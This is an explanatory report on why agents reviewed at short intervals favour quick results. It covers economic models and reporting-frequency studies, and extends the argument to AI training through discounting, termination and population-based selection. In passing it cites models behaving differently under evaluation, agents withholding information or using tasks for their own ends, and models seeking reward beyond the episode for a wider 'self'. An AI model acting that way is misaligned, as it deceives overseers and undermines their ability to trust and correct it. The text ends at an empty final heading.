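# Why agents reviewed at short intervals favour short-term results

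## Delegation, reviews and time horizons

When one party delegates a task to another, economists call the first the principal and the second the agent. Examples are shareholders and a chief executive, a city council and a builder, or a software company and the AI system it has set to work on a program. The principal can rarely watch everything the agent does, so it reviews the work from time to time and pays, corrects or replaces the agent according to what it sees. A long-standing worry is that an agent reviewed at short intervals will favour work that shows results by the next review over work that would be worth more later. This is usually called short-termism or myopia. More exactly, short-termism is choosing a quick project, which shows results earlier, over a slow project, which is worth more to the principal in total.

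In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) extend the idea of delegation to AI systems. A person can delegate to a model, a model to another model, or a model to a person. They define delegation as handing over authority and responsibility along with the task. This creates the principal–agent problem, in which the agent's motives differ from the principal's and the agent may withhold information or use the task for its own ends. They think that most AI agents of early 2026 arguably had no such hidden agenda, though they also cite experiments in which models behaved differently under evaluation. Even an agent with no hidden agenda can be short-termist, because it can do exactly what its scores reward and still pick the wrong project if the scores favour it.

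### Interval, window and consequence date

The review interval is the time between the principal's checks on the agent's work. The scoring window is the period whose results count toward a given score. The consequence date is when a score affects the agent, for instance through pay, dismissal or, for an AI model, a training update. In many jobs all three follow the same schedule. For example, a sales manager looks at the figures at the end of the quarter, scores that quarter and pays a bonus on it. But the manager could instead look at the figures every Monday, score the whole year and pay the bonus in January. Tomašev and colleagues note that monitoring can be continuous, periodic or triggered by events, but this describes only the review interval and leaves the scoring window and consequence date open.

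Renewable fixed-term contracts are widespread among executives, according to *Contract Length and Severance Pay* (Vladimirov, 2021). The expiry of such a contract is a consequence date that the board sets separately from the firm's reporting calendar. In Vladimirov's model, the board chooses the contract length by weighing the cost of replacing managers against the likelihood that managers will make results look better than they are, which is known as window dressing.

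For an AI model in training, the scoring window is often the episode, one run at a task from start to finish. A designer can set a short window and still get a model that pursues reward over a longer one. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* distinguishes a model that seeks reward only on the current episode from one that seeks it for some wider "self", such as all models that share its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour).

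### A four-quarter example

Suppose an agent has a year and must choose between two projects. The quick project yields 3 in each of the four quarters, 12 in total. The slow project yields nothing for three quarters and then 20 in the fourth. The agent's pay is a fixed share of output, so output can stand in for pay. Gigler, Kanodia and colleagues (2012), in *How Frequent Financial Reporting Causes Managerial Short-Termism*, define short-term and long-term projects in much the same way. The short-term project tends to bring in more cash early, but the long-term project's cumulative cash eventually overtakes it. In this example, that happens in the last quarter. After three quarters, the quick project has yielded 9 and the slow project nothing, even though the slow project yields more over the year.

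Now suppose the principal reviews every quarter and pays for that quarter's output, and the agent is patient and certain to stay for the year. The agent compares 12 with 20 and picks the slow project. It loses nothing from the three reviews with no output, because the payments add up over the year. Weekly reviews would give the same result. So frequent reviews alone do not cause short-termism; some further condition is needed.

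The risk of dismissal can make an agent prefer the quick project. Suppose an agent with no output to show survives each review with probability *s*, and a dismissed agent earns nothing further. An agent on the quick project always has output to show, so they keep their job. An agent on the slow project must survive three empty reviews to collect the 20, so the project's expected value is 20 × *s*³. This exceeds the quick project's 12 only if *s* is above about 0.84. If *s* is 0.9, the slow project is worth 14.6 and the agent still chooses it. If *s* is 0.8, it is worth 10.2 and the agent chooses the quick project, even though a one-in-five chance of dismissal after an empty quarter does not seem harsh.

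With a single annual review the problem vanishes, because the only review comes when the 20 is already in hand. The same sum for other schedules, with the quick project's 12 spread evenly over the year and the slow project's 20 arriving at the end, gives these thresholds:

| Reviews per year | Empty reviews before the payoff | Survival chance per review that the slow project needs |
|---|---|---|
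| 1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 1 | above 0.60 |
| 4 | 3 | above 0.84 |
| 12 | 11 | above 0.95 |
| 52 | 51 | above 0.99 |

The comparison assumes that *s* stays the same as reviews become more frequent, but it may not. A principal who checks every week may forgive a week without results far more readily than an annual reviewer would forgive a year without them. The agent cares about the chance of lasting until the payoff, which in this example must exceed 60 percent regardless of the number of reviews. Frequent review does harm here to the extent that each extra review gives the principal another occasion to dismiss the agent.

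Whether the principal's loss comes from the agent's choice or from the dismissal rule depends on whether a successor can finish the slow project. If a successor can, the slow project is worth 20 to the principal even if the agent is dismissed, and the principal loses 8 when the agent picks the quick project. If the slow project ends when the agent is dismissed, then at *s* = 0.8 it is worth only 10.2 to the principal as well as to the agent. The quick project is then the right choice given the dismissal rule, and the principal loses the 8 because of the rule.

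Frequent review can also produce the drift toward short-term results without any risk of dismissal if it is combined with discounting or with a measure that omits future value. An agent who discounts values early pay above late pay, and so favours the quick project when pay follows each quarter. If the agent is instead paid once at the end of the year, both sums arrive on the same day and discounting favours neither project. A measure omits future value if, for example, the agent's scoring window closes after the third quarter, perhaps because a posting ends then. The quick project then scores 9 and the slow one 0, so even a patient agent with a secure job will favour the quick project.

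The remaining requirement is hidden information. Gigler and colleagues model a manager who has no career worries and wants only what the firm's current shareholders want, some of whom will sell their shares early. The researchers show that this impatience, however extreme, does not create short-term pressure by itself, because investors who could see that the manager had chosen the inferior project would immediately bid the share price down. The pressure appears only when outsiders know less than the manager and must infer the firm's prospects from early results.

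### How a review reaches a person

Workplace evaluations affect pay, the assignment of tasks, promotion and retention, as Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange note. Each of these can influence employees before the review, because they know or guess what it will lead to and plan accordingly. Some discourage slow work more than others. Pay that is proportional to output adds up over the year, as in the patient agent's case, so an employee can make up for a weak quarter later. A dismissed employee has no such chance, and a missed promotion may be nearly as final if the post goes to someone else.

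The principal sets the survival chance *s*, and different principals set it differently. In *CEO Turnover Performance Sensitivity in Private Firms*, Gao, Harford and Li found that public companies with more short-term investors replaced their chief executives more often, and that the replacements depended more strongly on performance. They treat this as suggestive evidence of investor myopia. That seems about right, since companies that attract short-term investors may differ in other ways, and a higher rate of dismissal does not alone show that the surviving executives chose quicker projects. But a higher rate of dismissal is the condition under which the four-quarter sum favours the quicker project over the slow one.

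A principal who fears short-termism does not have to rely on dismissal. In *Managerial Short-Termism, Turnover Policy, and the Dynamics of Incentives*, Varas (2018) analyses a manager who can finish a project sooner by cutting its quality, which the principal observes only imperfectly. The principal can make payments depend on long-term outcomes, which lengthens what this report calls the scoring window, and the best contract may involve no termination.

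### How a review reaches an AI model

Many AI systems acquire their behaviour partly through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for how they turn out, and is adjusted to make high reward more likely. The aim is usually to maximise the return, which is the current reward plus all later rewards, with each later reward multiplied by a discount factor once for every step of delay. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1. A late reward counts as much as an early one when γ is 1, while only the reward for the next action counts when γ is 0. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls training with γ at 0 myopic optimization.

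A discount factor can also represent the risk of being switched off. If an outside controller ends the run with probability 1 − γ at every step, the expected total reward equals the discounted sum. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that this may be inaccurate when termination depends on what the agent does. It does in the four-quarter example, where only an agent with nothing to show is at risk. This puts slow work at a greater disadvantage than the same risk applied to every agent would. If both projects carried the same risk at every review, the quick one would be worth 3 × (1 + *s* + *s*² + *s*³), and the slow one would be worth more whenever *s* exceeded about 0.74, instead of 0.84.

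Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022) model termination that depends on the agent's behaviour in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*. An observer adds up penalties for what the agent has done so far, and the chance of termination rises with the total. Once stopped, the agent earns nothing for the rest of the episode. If the observer penalised quarters without results, the agent would be more likely to be stopped at a third empty review than at a first. That would be worse for the slow project than the constant *s* of the example. Good behaviour can lower the total in this model, but an agent on a slow project has few results to offset the penalties until the project ends.

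Reviews affect behaviour most directly through training updates. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, reinforcement learning increases the influence of the patterns inside a model that led to rewarded behaviour. A coding model whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a second model will come to favour whatever raises that sum. Unlike a bonus, which gives a person a reason to weigh against others, an update changes the system that will make the next choice, whether or not that system represents the review. If each quarter in the example were a separate episode with its own update, the first stage of the slow project would earn 0 while the quick one earned 3. Training would then tend to weaken the behaviour that begins slow projects long before any of them earned the 20.

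Developers also select among versions of a model when they test them before deciding whether to release them, and some training methods include such selection. In population-based training, a program trains many agents in parallel, ranks them at intervals and replaces the worst with slightly altered copies of the best. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) studied how the interval affects the results. They trained 32 agents at a time on five tasks in which simulated bodies learn to move, replacing the bottom quarter after every million steps, and compared the results with those of 32 agents that started from random settings and were never replaced.

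After 50 million steps, the populations with and without frequent selection were roughly level overall, though frequent selection led by 3,822 points to 3,309 on a two-legged walking task. After a billion steps, the population without selection was ahead on four of the five tasks. On the walking task it led by 7,005 to 3,870, as the frequently selected population had gained only about 50 points in 950 million steps. Doulazmi and colleagues attribute this partly to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Lowering it improves results immediately but reduces the search for anything better, so agents with low rates rank highest early on and their copies fill the population. Copying also makes the agents more alike, and that alone was sometimes enough to make the population fall behind, even when the settings were held fixed.

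The experiment is unusually good at separating the effect of measurement from the effect of replacement. The program measured performance every million steps in all conditions but varied how often a measurement led to replacement. Populations with replacement every 10, 25 or 50 million steps mostly did better than the one with no replacement, and the best interval differed from task to task. So selection was useful, and the damage came from doing it too soon. The agents also didn't need to anticipate replacement. In the four-quarter example, the agent abandons the slow project because it foresees dismissal, whereas here the program removes slow starters by rank. These agents are simulated bodies, not language models, but the mechanism requires only that early scores be a poor guide to late ones.

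The last channel is text that a model reads while it works, such as comments and scores from earlier attempts. The evidence on this channel conflicts. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave language models a task repeatedly, each time including all previous answers and their numerical scores in the prompt. The answers improved over the rounds in arithmetic puzzles, creative writing, simulated science experiments and competition mathematics, with no change to the models' weights. Performance fell when the scores were left out. *Reward Is Enough* concludes that the models perform a form of reinforcement learning as they read.

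Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, reproduced the improvement and then changed the scores. Reversing them, so that the best attempts had the worst scores, lowered performance only slightly, and using random scores or none made almost no difference. In a stricter test that showed the same past attempts in every condition, the true scores gave a distinct advantage in 14 of 360 pairings of task and model. The models did respond to the attempts themselves. Showing one model earlier programs without scores raised the share of its outputs that matched one of those programs from 16 to 34 percent.

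The tampering makes the second experiment the better test of whether scores matter, at least for the small and mid-sized models it covered. Its results suggest that a low interim score in a model's notes may do little to deter it from a slow project, while a long record of quick projects may lead it to produce more of them. However, both experiments tested scores attached to past attempts, which is a narrower case than telling a model that someone will check its work on Friday.

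## How early reports make quick projects look better

Good projects tend to show good results early, so a strong first quarter gives a reviewer reason to think better of the project and the agent behind it. The agent knows this, and so has a reason to pick whatever yields a strong first quarter. A reviewer who can't see that choice has to guess how much to allow for it. Economists have worked out the consequences mainly for company managers, who are reviewed by the employers who set their wages and the investors who set the share price.

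Narayanan (1985) gave an early version of this argument in *Managerial Incentives for Short-Term Results*. The manager has private information about their own decisions, and chooses what brings profits forward in the hope of gaining a reputation and higher wages sooner, even where shareholders would do better with the slower option. Narayanan found this temptation weaker for managers with more experience or longer contracts, and in riskier firms. The effect of contract length is the least surprising, since a long contract presumably delays the pay rise that a better reputation brings. The effects of experience and risk are easier to understand with a model of how employers learn about ability.

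### Learning about a manager's ability

Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, treats a manager's yearly output as the sum of ability, effort and luck. At the start, the manager and the employers share the same estimate of the manager's ability, but none of them knows it for certain. Employers compete for the manager and pay each year's wage in advance, equal to the output they expect. No contract ties pay to output, so a manager who worked for only one year would have no reason to make an effort. Over several years, the manager has a reason to work because this year's output changes the employers' estimate of ability and therefore next year's wage.

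The size of the change depends on how sure the employers already are. Their new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and the latest output, after they subtract the effort they expect. The weight on the latest output is

*h*ₑ / (*h* + *h*ₑ),

where *h* is the precision of the old estimate (one divided by its variance) and *h*ₑ is the precision of a single year's output as a sign of ability. If the two are equal at the start and ability never changes, the first year's output gets a weight of 1/2, the second year's 1/3 and the tenth year's 1/11. A newcomer has the most to gain from one good year, which fits Narayanan's result on experience. Where luck plays a larger part in output, *h*ₑ is smaller and every year counts for less. That may be why the temptation is weaker in riskier firms.

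The employers can work out how hard the manager will try, so the effort doesn't mislead them about the manager's ability. But a manager who slackened would look less able than they really are, so the manager has to keep trying. Holmström likens this to a rat race.

In this model the pressure does some good, because the manager can raise output only by working. If ability is fixed, effort falls to zero as employers become certain of it. If ability drifts over the years, employers always have more to learn, and effort settles at a steady level. At that level, the manager's marginal disutility of effort per unit of added output is γ(1 − μ)/(1 − γμ), where γ is the manager's discount factor and μ is the weight that employers leave on their old estimate. The efficient value is 1. With γ at 0.9 and μ at 0.5, it is 0.82. If output is so noisy that μ is 0.9, it drops to 0.47. More accurate observation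 brings effort closer to the efficient level because the manager is rewarded sooner. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected several errors in the derivation, including a sum that began one period too early, and left the results qualitatively the same.

Holmström is less optimistic about the choice of investments. Suppose a talented manager's projects succeed with probability 0.8 and an untalented manager's with probability 0.4, and employers think the two types equally likely. After a success they put the chance of talent at 2/3, and after a failure at 1/4. Weighted by how often each happens, these average 1/2, the employers' starting estimate. Investing therefore can't improve the manager's reputation on average and only makes it riskier. If the wage is proportional to the estimated chance of talent, a risk-averse manager would rather say there was nothing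 worth investing in. This excessive caution harms the firm, but a preference for quick results also requires a way to improve today's figures at the expense of tomorrow's.

### Borrowing from next year's earnings

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) models a firm whose earnings have a lasting part, which drifts from year to year, and a temporary part, which is luck. Neither the manager nor investors can tell the two apart. The manager can secretly raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount of next year's, for instance by selling an asset too early, neglecting customers or charging prices that will lose the firm market share. The first dollar added this year reduces next year's earnings by a dollar plus the normal return, *r*. Each further dollar reduces them by more, because the manager sacrifices the least profitable opportunities first. The firm is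 worth most when the manager doesn't shift any earnings forward in this way.

The manager puts a weight π on today's share price and 1 − π on next year's earnings. The weight on today's price could reflect the chance of a takeover, a need to issue new shares, or the fraction of their own shares that the manager is about to sell. Investors forecast the firm's future from its past earnings and give this year's figure a weight *w*. An extra dollar today leads them to expect *w* more dollars in every later year, which adds *w*/*r* to the share price. The manager keeps borrowing until the last dollar costs next year's earnings

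(1 + *r*)/(1 − π) × (1 + π*w*/*r*).

When π is 0, this equals 1 + *r* and the manager borrows nothing. If *r* is 10 percent, π is 0.1 and *w* is 0.5, the formula gives 1.83, so the manager passes up investments that would return as much as 83 percent. If *w* is 0.1 instead, the manager passes up returns of as much as 34 percent. The inputs are invented, but they show how strong the pressure can be when investors expect one good year to be followed by many more.

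Investors anticipate the borrowing and subtract it from reported earnings. Stein compares the outcome to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would prefer that the manager borrow nothing and investors take earnings at face value. But if investors did so, the manager would gain by borrowing. And if the manager stopped borrowing while investors kept subtracting, they would undervalue the firm. Stein therefore argues that managers will try to fool the market even though they can't succeed.

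The economist Michael Jensen cited two facts against the idea that share prices make managers short-sighted. Prices tend to rise when firms announce new investment, and start-ups such as Genentech had high share prices while they were losing money. Stein's model is consistent with both. A manager who insists on an 83 percent return announces only excellent projects, so investors are right to welcome any announcement. Investors can learn little from a start-up's current losses about a product it has yet to develop, so *w* is small and the manager feels little pressure. These are good replies, but they also show how hard the model would be to disprove. Stein concedes that conventional tests on accounting data may miss the problem, because managers are most likely to sacrifice investments that accounts don't show separately, and less likely to sacrifice something like a new factory.

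Stein also offers one suggestive case. In 1980 the chip maker Analog Devices set up a subsidiary to finance small technology firms, whose profits and losses did not appear in Analog's own earnings. In 1985 a change in accounting standards required Analog to include them. The subsidiary invested $9.7 million in 1984 but only $4.5 million in 1986 and $6.1 million in 1987, while Analog's spending on its own research kept growing briskly. This is a single firm, and other things may have changed. But Analog was reporting no more often than before, so if the new standard caused the drop, it did so by changing what the reports included, not how often they came out.

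### A market that cannot see the project

In Stein's model, a manager decides how much of the firm's future earnings to give up to raise current earnings. Gigler and colleagues instead model a choice between whole projects and vary how often the firm reports.

The firm's prospects are either good or bad, and nobody observes which. The manager receives a private signal about them, then decides whether to invest and in which project. The slow and quick projects cost the same, so investors can see that the firm has invested but not in what. Some shareholders will sell at an early date and the rest at a later one. At the start, shareholders all know the probability of having to sell early, α, but not whether they will have to. The manager acts for these shareholders and so maximises α times the expected early price plus 1 − α times the expected later price. A higher α means more impatient shareholders.

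Investors set each price equal to the value they expect the firm to have. They start from the project they believe the manager has chosen and update their view of the firm's prospects with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. They see the results at both dates if reporting is frequent, but only the cumulative result at the later date if it is infrequent.

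A numerical example shows what can go wrong. At the start, the firm has already decided to invest, and good and bad prospects are equally likely.

| | Slow project | Quick project |
|---|---|---|
| Value if prospects are good | 100 | 90 |
| Value if prospects are bad | 40 | 30 |
| Average value | 70 | 60 |
| Chance of a high early result if prospects are good | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Chance of a high early result if prospects are bad | 0.2 | 0.5 |

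The slow project is worth 10 more whatever the firm's prospects, while the quick one is more likely to show a high early result. Suppose investors expect the slow project. The probability of a high result is then 0.4, and three quarters of the firms that show one have good prospects. Investors who see a high result therefore pay ¾ × 100 + ¼ × 40 = 85. After a low result, the chance of good prospects is one third, and they pay 60. The early price averages 0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 60 = 70, which is what the slow project is worth on average.

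Now the manager secretly switches to the quick project. The probability of a high result rises sharply to 0.7, and investors still pay 85 when they see one because they think it came from a slow project. The expected early price rises to 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 60 = 77.5, although the true average value has fallen to 60.

If the later price reveals the true value, later sellers lose 10 on average from the switch and early sellers gain 7.5. The manager compares 77.5α + 60(1 − α) from switching with 70 from not switching, and so prefers to switch when α exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57.

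### Why impatience is not enough

The example shows why impatience alone does no harm. Suppose that all the shareholders sell early (α = 1), but investors can see which project the manager chose. Investors would pay 68.6 for a quick project with a high early result and 40 for one with a low result, an average of 60. Switching to the quick project would cost the early sellers 10 on average, so the manager would stay with the slow one.

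Gigler and colleagues prove for their general model that when investors know everything the manager knows, it makes no difference how the manager weighs early prices against later ones. The price expected after the next report equals the value investors see today, so the expected early and later prices are the same.

To gain from switching to the quick project, the manager needs an early report to influence as well as hidden information. With infrequent reporting, investors who expect the slow project pay 70 at the early date whatever the manager has done. Switching therefore gains nothing early and loses 10 later. In Gigler and colleagues' model, short-termism never occurs under infrequent reporting, however impatient the shareholders are.

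| What investors know at the early date | Expected early price if the manager picks the slow project | Expected early price if the manager picks the quick project |
|---|---|---|
| The result and the project | 70 | 60 |
| The result only, and they expect the slow project | 70 | 77.5 |
| The result only, and they expect the quick project | 51.4 | 60 |
| Neither, and they expect the slow project | 70 | 70 |

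The early sellers can expect more than 70, the true value of the slow project, only in the second row. A principal could remove that temptation either by withholding the early result or by finding out which project the agent has chosen. Finding out the agent's choice preserves the information in early results, but it may be hard to do. Gigler and colleagues assume that managers base their choices on detailed knowledge that is soft, sensitive and impossible for outsiders to verify.

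### A loss without a dupe

If α is above 4/7, investors will stop expecting the slow project, because they can do the same calculation as the manager. They will expect the quick one instead, and pay 68.6 after a high result and 40 after a low one. The price averages 60, so nobody is fooled, but the original shareholders have lost 10.

If the manager switched back to the slow project, investors would not know. They would see a high result only 40 percent of the time, and would judge each low result as if it came from a quick project, where it is a bad sign. The expected early price would fall to 51.4. With the later price at 70, the manager would gain from switching back only if α is below 7/13, or about 0.54.

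The two thresholds differ, and between 0.54 and 0.57 the manager chooses whichever project investors expect. Two firms with identical projects and equally impatient shareholders could therefore behave differently because investors expected different things of them. Gigler and colleagues find such a range in their general model too. The thresholds can also fall in the opposite order, in which case neither expectation is stable between them and the manager must choose at random.

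The impatient shareholders gain nothing from the quick project once investors expect it, since they too sell for 60 on average instead of 70. Before the manager chooses, they would bind the firm to the slow project if they could. This fits Bebchuk and Levit's finding that short-term investors have the same preferences as long-term shareholders over governance structures, pay schemes and the selection of directors.

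Gigler and colleagues doubt that paying the manager only for long-run cash would bind the firm to the slow project. If the contract persuaded investors to expect that project and pay accordingly, the current shareholders would then want the manager to switch to the quick project, so that they could sell at an average of 77.5. Buyers would foresee this and would not believe the promise. To make it binding, current shareholders would need a contract with future shareholders, who are an anonymous crowd.

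The argument is persuasive for a firm that can quietly change its manager's instructions, but weaker if the contract is public and hard to change. It also depends on the owners selling to outsiders. An employer who plans to keep the project until it pays off has no buyer to impress, so they can reward long-run results without being tempted to undo the arrangement.

### What early reports prevent

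The example so far shows only the harm from early reporting, because it leaves out the decision whether to invest at all. Gigler and colleagues show that a firm that never reported would be much worse off. They assume that the average project loses money, so a firm should invest only if its manager has seen a favourable signal. If investors believed that managers followed this rule, they would value any firm that invested at more than the cost of its project. Managers with unfavourable signals would then invest too, and the belief would no longer be true. Investors would end up valuing every firm that invested as if it had an average project, which is worth less than it costs, so no manager would invest, however good their signal. If the average project made money instead, every manager would invest, including those with hopeless projects.

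A report at the later date deters some bad investments. A manager with a poor signal expects poor results to lower the share price, so managers with the worst signals don't invest. Others still invest in projects that they expect to lose money, because investors can't distinguish their firms from better ones until the report arrives. These bad investments are more common when shareholders are impatient, since more shareholders will have sold before the report.

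An early report prevents some of these cases. Suppose either project in the example costs 57 and α is 0.5, which is low enough for the manager to prefer the slow project to the quick one. Suppose also that one manager privately knows that the chance of good prospects is only 0.1. Their slow project is worth 46 on average, so investing would lose 11. Such managers are rare enough that investors' prices stay as before. Without an early report, the early price is 70 and the later one averages 46. The shareholders can expect 58, which is more than the cost, so the manager invests. With an early report, the chance of a high result is only 0.24 and the early price averages 66. The shareholders can then expect only 56, which is less than the cost, so the manager doesn't invest.

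When shareholders are patient enough for the slow project to survive, frequent reports are better because they deter bad investments without causing short-termism. When shareholders are less patient, frequent reports make every firm that invests choose the quick project, though they may still deter some projects that would lose money. Infrequent reporting is then better if the value lost by choosing quick projects exceeds the losses avoided by deterring bad ones. Sometimes frequent reports avoid no such losses, because managers are as willing to invest in a bad quick project as they would have been to invest in a bad slow one under infrequent reporting.

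Gigler and colleagues distinguish between efficient prices and an efficient economy. Investors learn more about a firm from an extra report, but the manager may respond to the reporting requirement by making decisions that lower the firm's value. This effect doesn't appear in studies that hold the firm's decisions fixed, so their results tend to support more disclosure whenever it is cheap to produce.

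*Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism* (Davis, Cox and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment that tested both sides of the trade-off. Frequent reporting caused a modest amount of short-termism and did not reduce the overinvestment seen with infrequent reporting. Letting managers make non-binding announcements of their investment plans did reduce overinvestment, but only when reports were infrequent. This is some evidence against relying on frequent reports to keep out bad projects, at least where managers have another way to communicate. However, laboratory subjects are not company managers, and the theory allows frequent reporting to have a benefit of any size, including none.

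### When the pressure runs the other way

Bebchuk and Stole (1994) show in *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment* that hidden information can lead to too little or too much long-run investment, depending on what investors can't see. If they can't see how much a firm invests in long-run projects, a manager who cares about the current share price invests too little. If they can see the amount but not how productive it is, the manager invests too much, presumably because heavy spending looks like a sign of good opportunities. A principal who checks how many hours an agent spends on long-term research, but can't judge the research, might therefore get too much of it.

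The kind of information matters as well as the amount. Frésard and colleagues (2023) theorise that managers underinvest because share prices reflect the value of their projects imperfectly, and that the problem is worse when investors learn about a different horizon from the one at which the project pays off. Better information about the distant future should then encourage long projects, and the researchers report that firms with such projects did invest more when this information improved. Improving it is a more hopeful remedy than withholding early reports. In the pricing example, an early measurement that predicted the slow project's final value would help the manager who chose it, whereas an early cash figure favours the manager who switched.

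Thakor (2020), in *Short-termism, Managerial Talent, and Firm Value*, questions whether the slow project is worth more to the principal. Managers in Thakor's model prefer long projects because they can take more from the firm for themselves, so some firms maximise their value by insisting on short ones. The slow project in the example is worth 10 more than the quick one before the manager takes anything. If it also let the manager divert 15 more, shareholders would be right to prefer the quick one and to ask for early results.

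## What firms did when reporting frequency changed

It is hard to test whether frequent reporting makes managers favour short-term results, because the firms that report more often are not a random sample. A company may choose to report more often when its business is changing, and the same change could alter how much it invests. Countries with quarterly reports also differ from countries without them in many other ways. The best evidence comes from a few occasions when a regulator or a stock exchange made some firms report more often while similar firms kept their existing schedule.

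### The American changes of 1955 to 1970

The New York Stock Exchange had pressed its companies for quarterly reports since the 1920s, and by the mid-1950s about 90 percent of its active domestic companies complied. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, required annual reports from the mid-1930s, semiannual reports from 1955 and quarterly reports from 1970. In 1962 the American Stock Exchange began to require quarterly reports from newly listed companies and to urge the rest to provide them. Around 1955, 1962 and 1970, some firms therefore had to report more often, while others already did.

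Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2017), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, formed 545 pairs, each with one firm that had to switch and one of similar size and broad industry that already reported quarterly. They compared how investment changed in the two groups, using up to five years of data on each side of the switch. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession, and of any lasting difference between the firms.

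Capital expenditure at the switching firms fell by 1.9 percent of total assets relative to their partners. In a wider sample that included voluntary switchers, the average firm spent 8.6 percent of its assets on capital projects each year, so the drop amounts to about a fifth of normal spending. It was still there three to five years later. Growth in net fixed assets, which also counts acquisitions and disposals, fell by 1.5 percent of total assets.

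Before the switch, the switching firms invested about 1.4 percent of assets more than their partners. Afterwards the gap was gone. This would be expected if quarterly reports hold investment down, because the partners already issued them. It would also be expected if the switching firms were young and fast-growing, and slowed down as they aged. To check this, Kraft and colleagues chose partners with similar earlier investment, profits, debt and cash, and found that capital expenditure still fell by 1.8 percent of assets. Allowing for each firm's age and retained earnings made little difference, and the two groups had not begun to diverge in the two years before the switch. A rival explanation would also have to affect the same kind of firm around 1955, 1962 and 1970.

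The study covers only investment in fixed assets such as plant and equipment, because more than 80 percent of the observations lacked a figure for research and development. Kraft and colleagues also had no data on managers' pay, takeover threats or impatient shareholders, so they could not check whether investment fell most where, according to the theory, managers are under the most pressure.

Some firms in the 1955 comparison may have published quarterly sales during years that count as annual reporting. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a proposal to relax the quarterly rule, notes that the agency collected quarterly sales figures from certain companies between 1946 and 1953. If those figures created pressure, the measured drop is probably too small.

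### Short-sightedness or discipline

A fall in investment can benefit shareholders if firms are cutting waste. In Gigler and colleagues' model, early reports can deter managers from projects that lose money. Kraft and colleagues therefore checked whether the switching firms had cut waste, which should let a firm produce as much as before with fewer assets. They found that sales per dollar of assets, return on assets and sales growth all declined.

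They also compared industries and found that investment fell mainly where capital spending takes longer to show up in earnings. Holdings that pay off sooner, such as inventories and credit to customers, did not fall. This comparison is more convincing than the one on productivity. Weak sales could be a cause of low investment rather than a result, but there is no obvious reason why a slump in demand would not also reduce inventories.

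Fu and colleagues (2020) studied the same historical setting and, according to the SEC's summary, found that more frequent reporting significantly reduced innovation. This extends the result to a kind of long-term work that Kraft and colleagues could not measure. But the two studies are not independent tests, because anything else that happened to the late reporters in those years could have distorted both.

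In 2012, Fu and colleagues found that the cost of capital fell by more than 0.6 percentage points for firms that reported more often, whether by choice or because they were required to. Cheaper capital should encourage investment, so if more frequent reporting also led firms to invest less, the pressure from early reports must have outweighed this effect.

Butler and colleagues (2007) studied how quickly share prices absorbed news about earnings. Prices began to absorb it faster at firms that chose to report more often, but not at firms that were required to. The result for compulsory reporting fits poorly with the claim that frequent reporting causes short-termism. In Gigler and colleagues' theory, an early report does harm by moving the share price early. If compulsory reports did not bring news into prices any sooner, it is harder to see why they would have led managers to cut investment.

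### Britain's narrative reports

The European Union considered requiring quarterly accounts in the early 2000s but rejected the idea, partly for fear of short-termism. Its 2004 directive required only an "interim management statement" from listed companies in each half of the year. Britain introduced this requirement in 2007 and dropped it in November 2014.

Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2019), in *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting*, compared British firms that had to start issuing these statements with firms that already reported quarterly by choice. Their main sample ran from 2005 to 2010. They examined capital expenditure, net fixed assets, research and development, and intangible assets, and found no sign that investment changed differently in the two groups. Because the financial crisis began soon after the rule took effect, they repeated the analysis without 2008–2010 and with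 2011–2013, and got the same result. It also held among firms that seemed most prone to underinvest.

The British rule required very little. A firm had to explain important events and describe its financial position in general terms, but it did not have to give sales or profits. The share of firms publishing both figures each quarter fell from 16 percent in 2005 to 8 percent in 2010. A statement without earnings gives investors little basis for judging a project early, so Kraft and colleagues find the lack of an effect unsurprising.

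That reply is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the British evidence. Among the firms that had always reported quarterly by choice, the share publishing both figures fell from 52 to 19 percent. If quarterly figures hold investment back, these firms should have invested more once many of them stopped publishing the figures, and a gap between the groups should have opened. Nallareddy and colleagues found no such gap. This isn't decisive, because a firm that dropped only one of the two figures is counted as having stopped.

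British managers also began to issue more forecasts. In 2005, 28 percent of firms gave guidance on the coming year's sales or earnings, and by 2010 half did. Many issued a forecast at the start of the year and then confirmed or revised it in the quarterly statement. So even without accounts, the statements were useful for checking progress against the forecast, and a manager who has published a forecast is under pressure to meet it.

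### Overproduction and cut budgets in the European Union

Ernstberger and colleagues (2017) measured a different sign of short-termism in the European Union, "real activities manipulation", in which a manager changes what the firm does to improve its reported profit. One method is to produce more than the firm can sell, which spreads fixed costs over more units and lowers the reported cost of each unit sold. Another is to cut spending that is easy to postpone. Firms that had to move from semiannual to quarterly reporting did more of both.

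Nallareddy and colleagues raise several objections to the study. It left out firms that already reported quarterly by choice and those whose quarterly reports gave no earnings. In one case, the estimated manipulation was 1.567 times the size of earnings, which is hard to believe. The most damaging objection is that the study's database fills in missing quarters from half-yearly figures, so a firm that reported £10 million for the half-year appears to have reported £5 million for each quarter. A researcher who relies on it can't reliably tell which firms published quarterly earnings.

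Even if the result is correct, it describes a smaller harm than the one in the American study. Kraft and colleagues give the example of a manager who puts off buying laboratory equipment to meet a quarterly target. The firm can buy the equipment next quarter, but it loses much more if a manager gives up the research programme because its early results will look poor.

### Where frequent reports did little harm or some good

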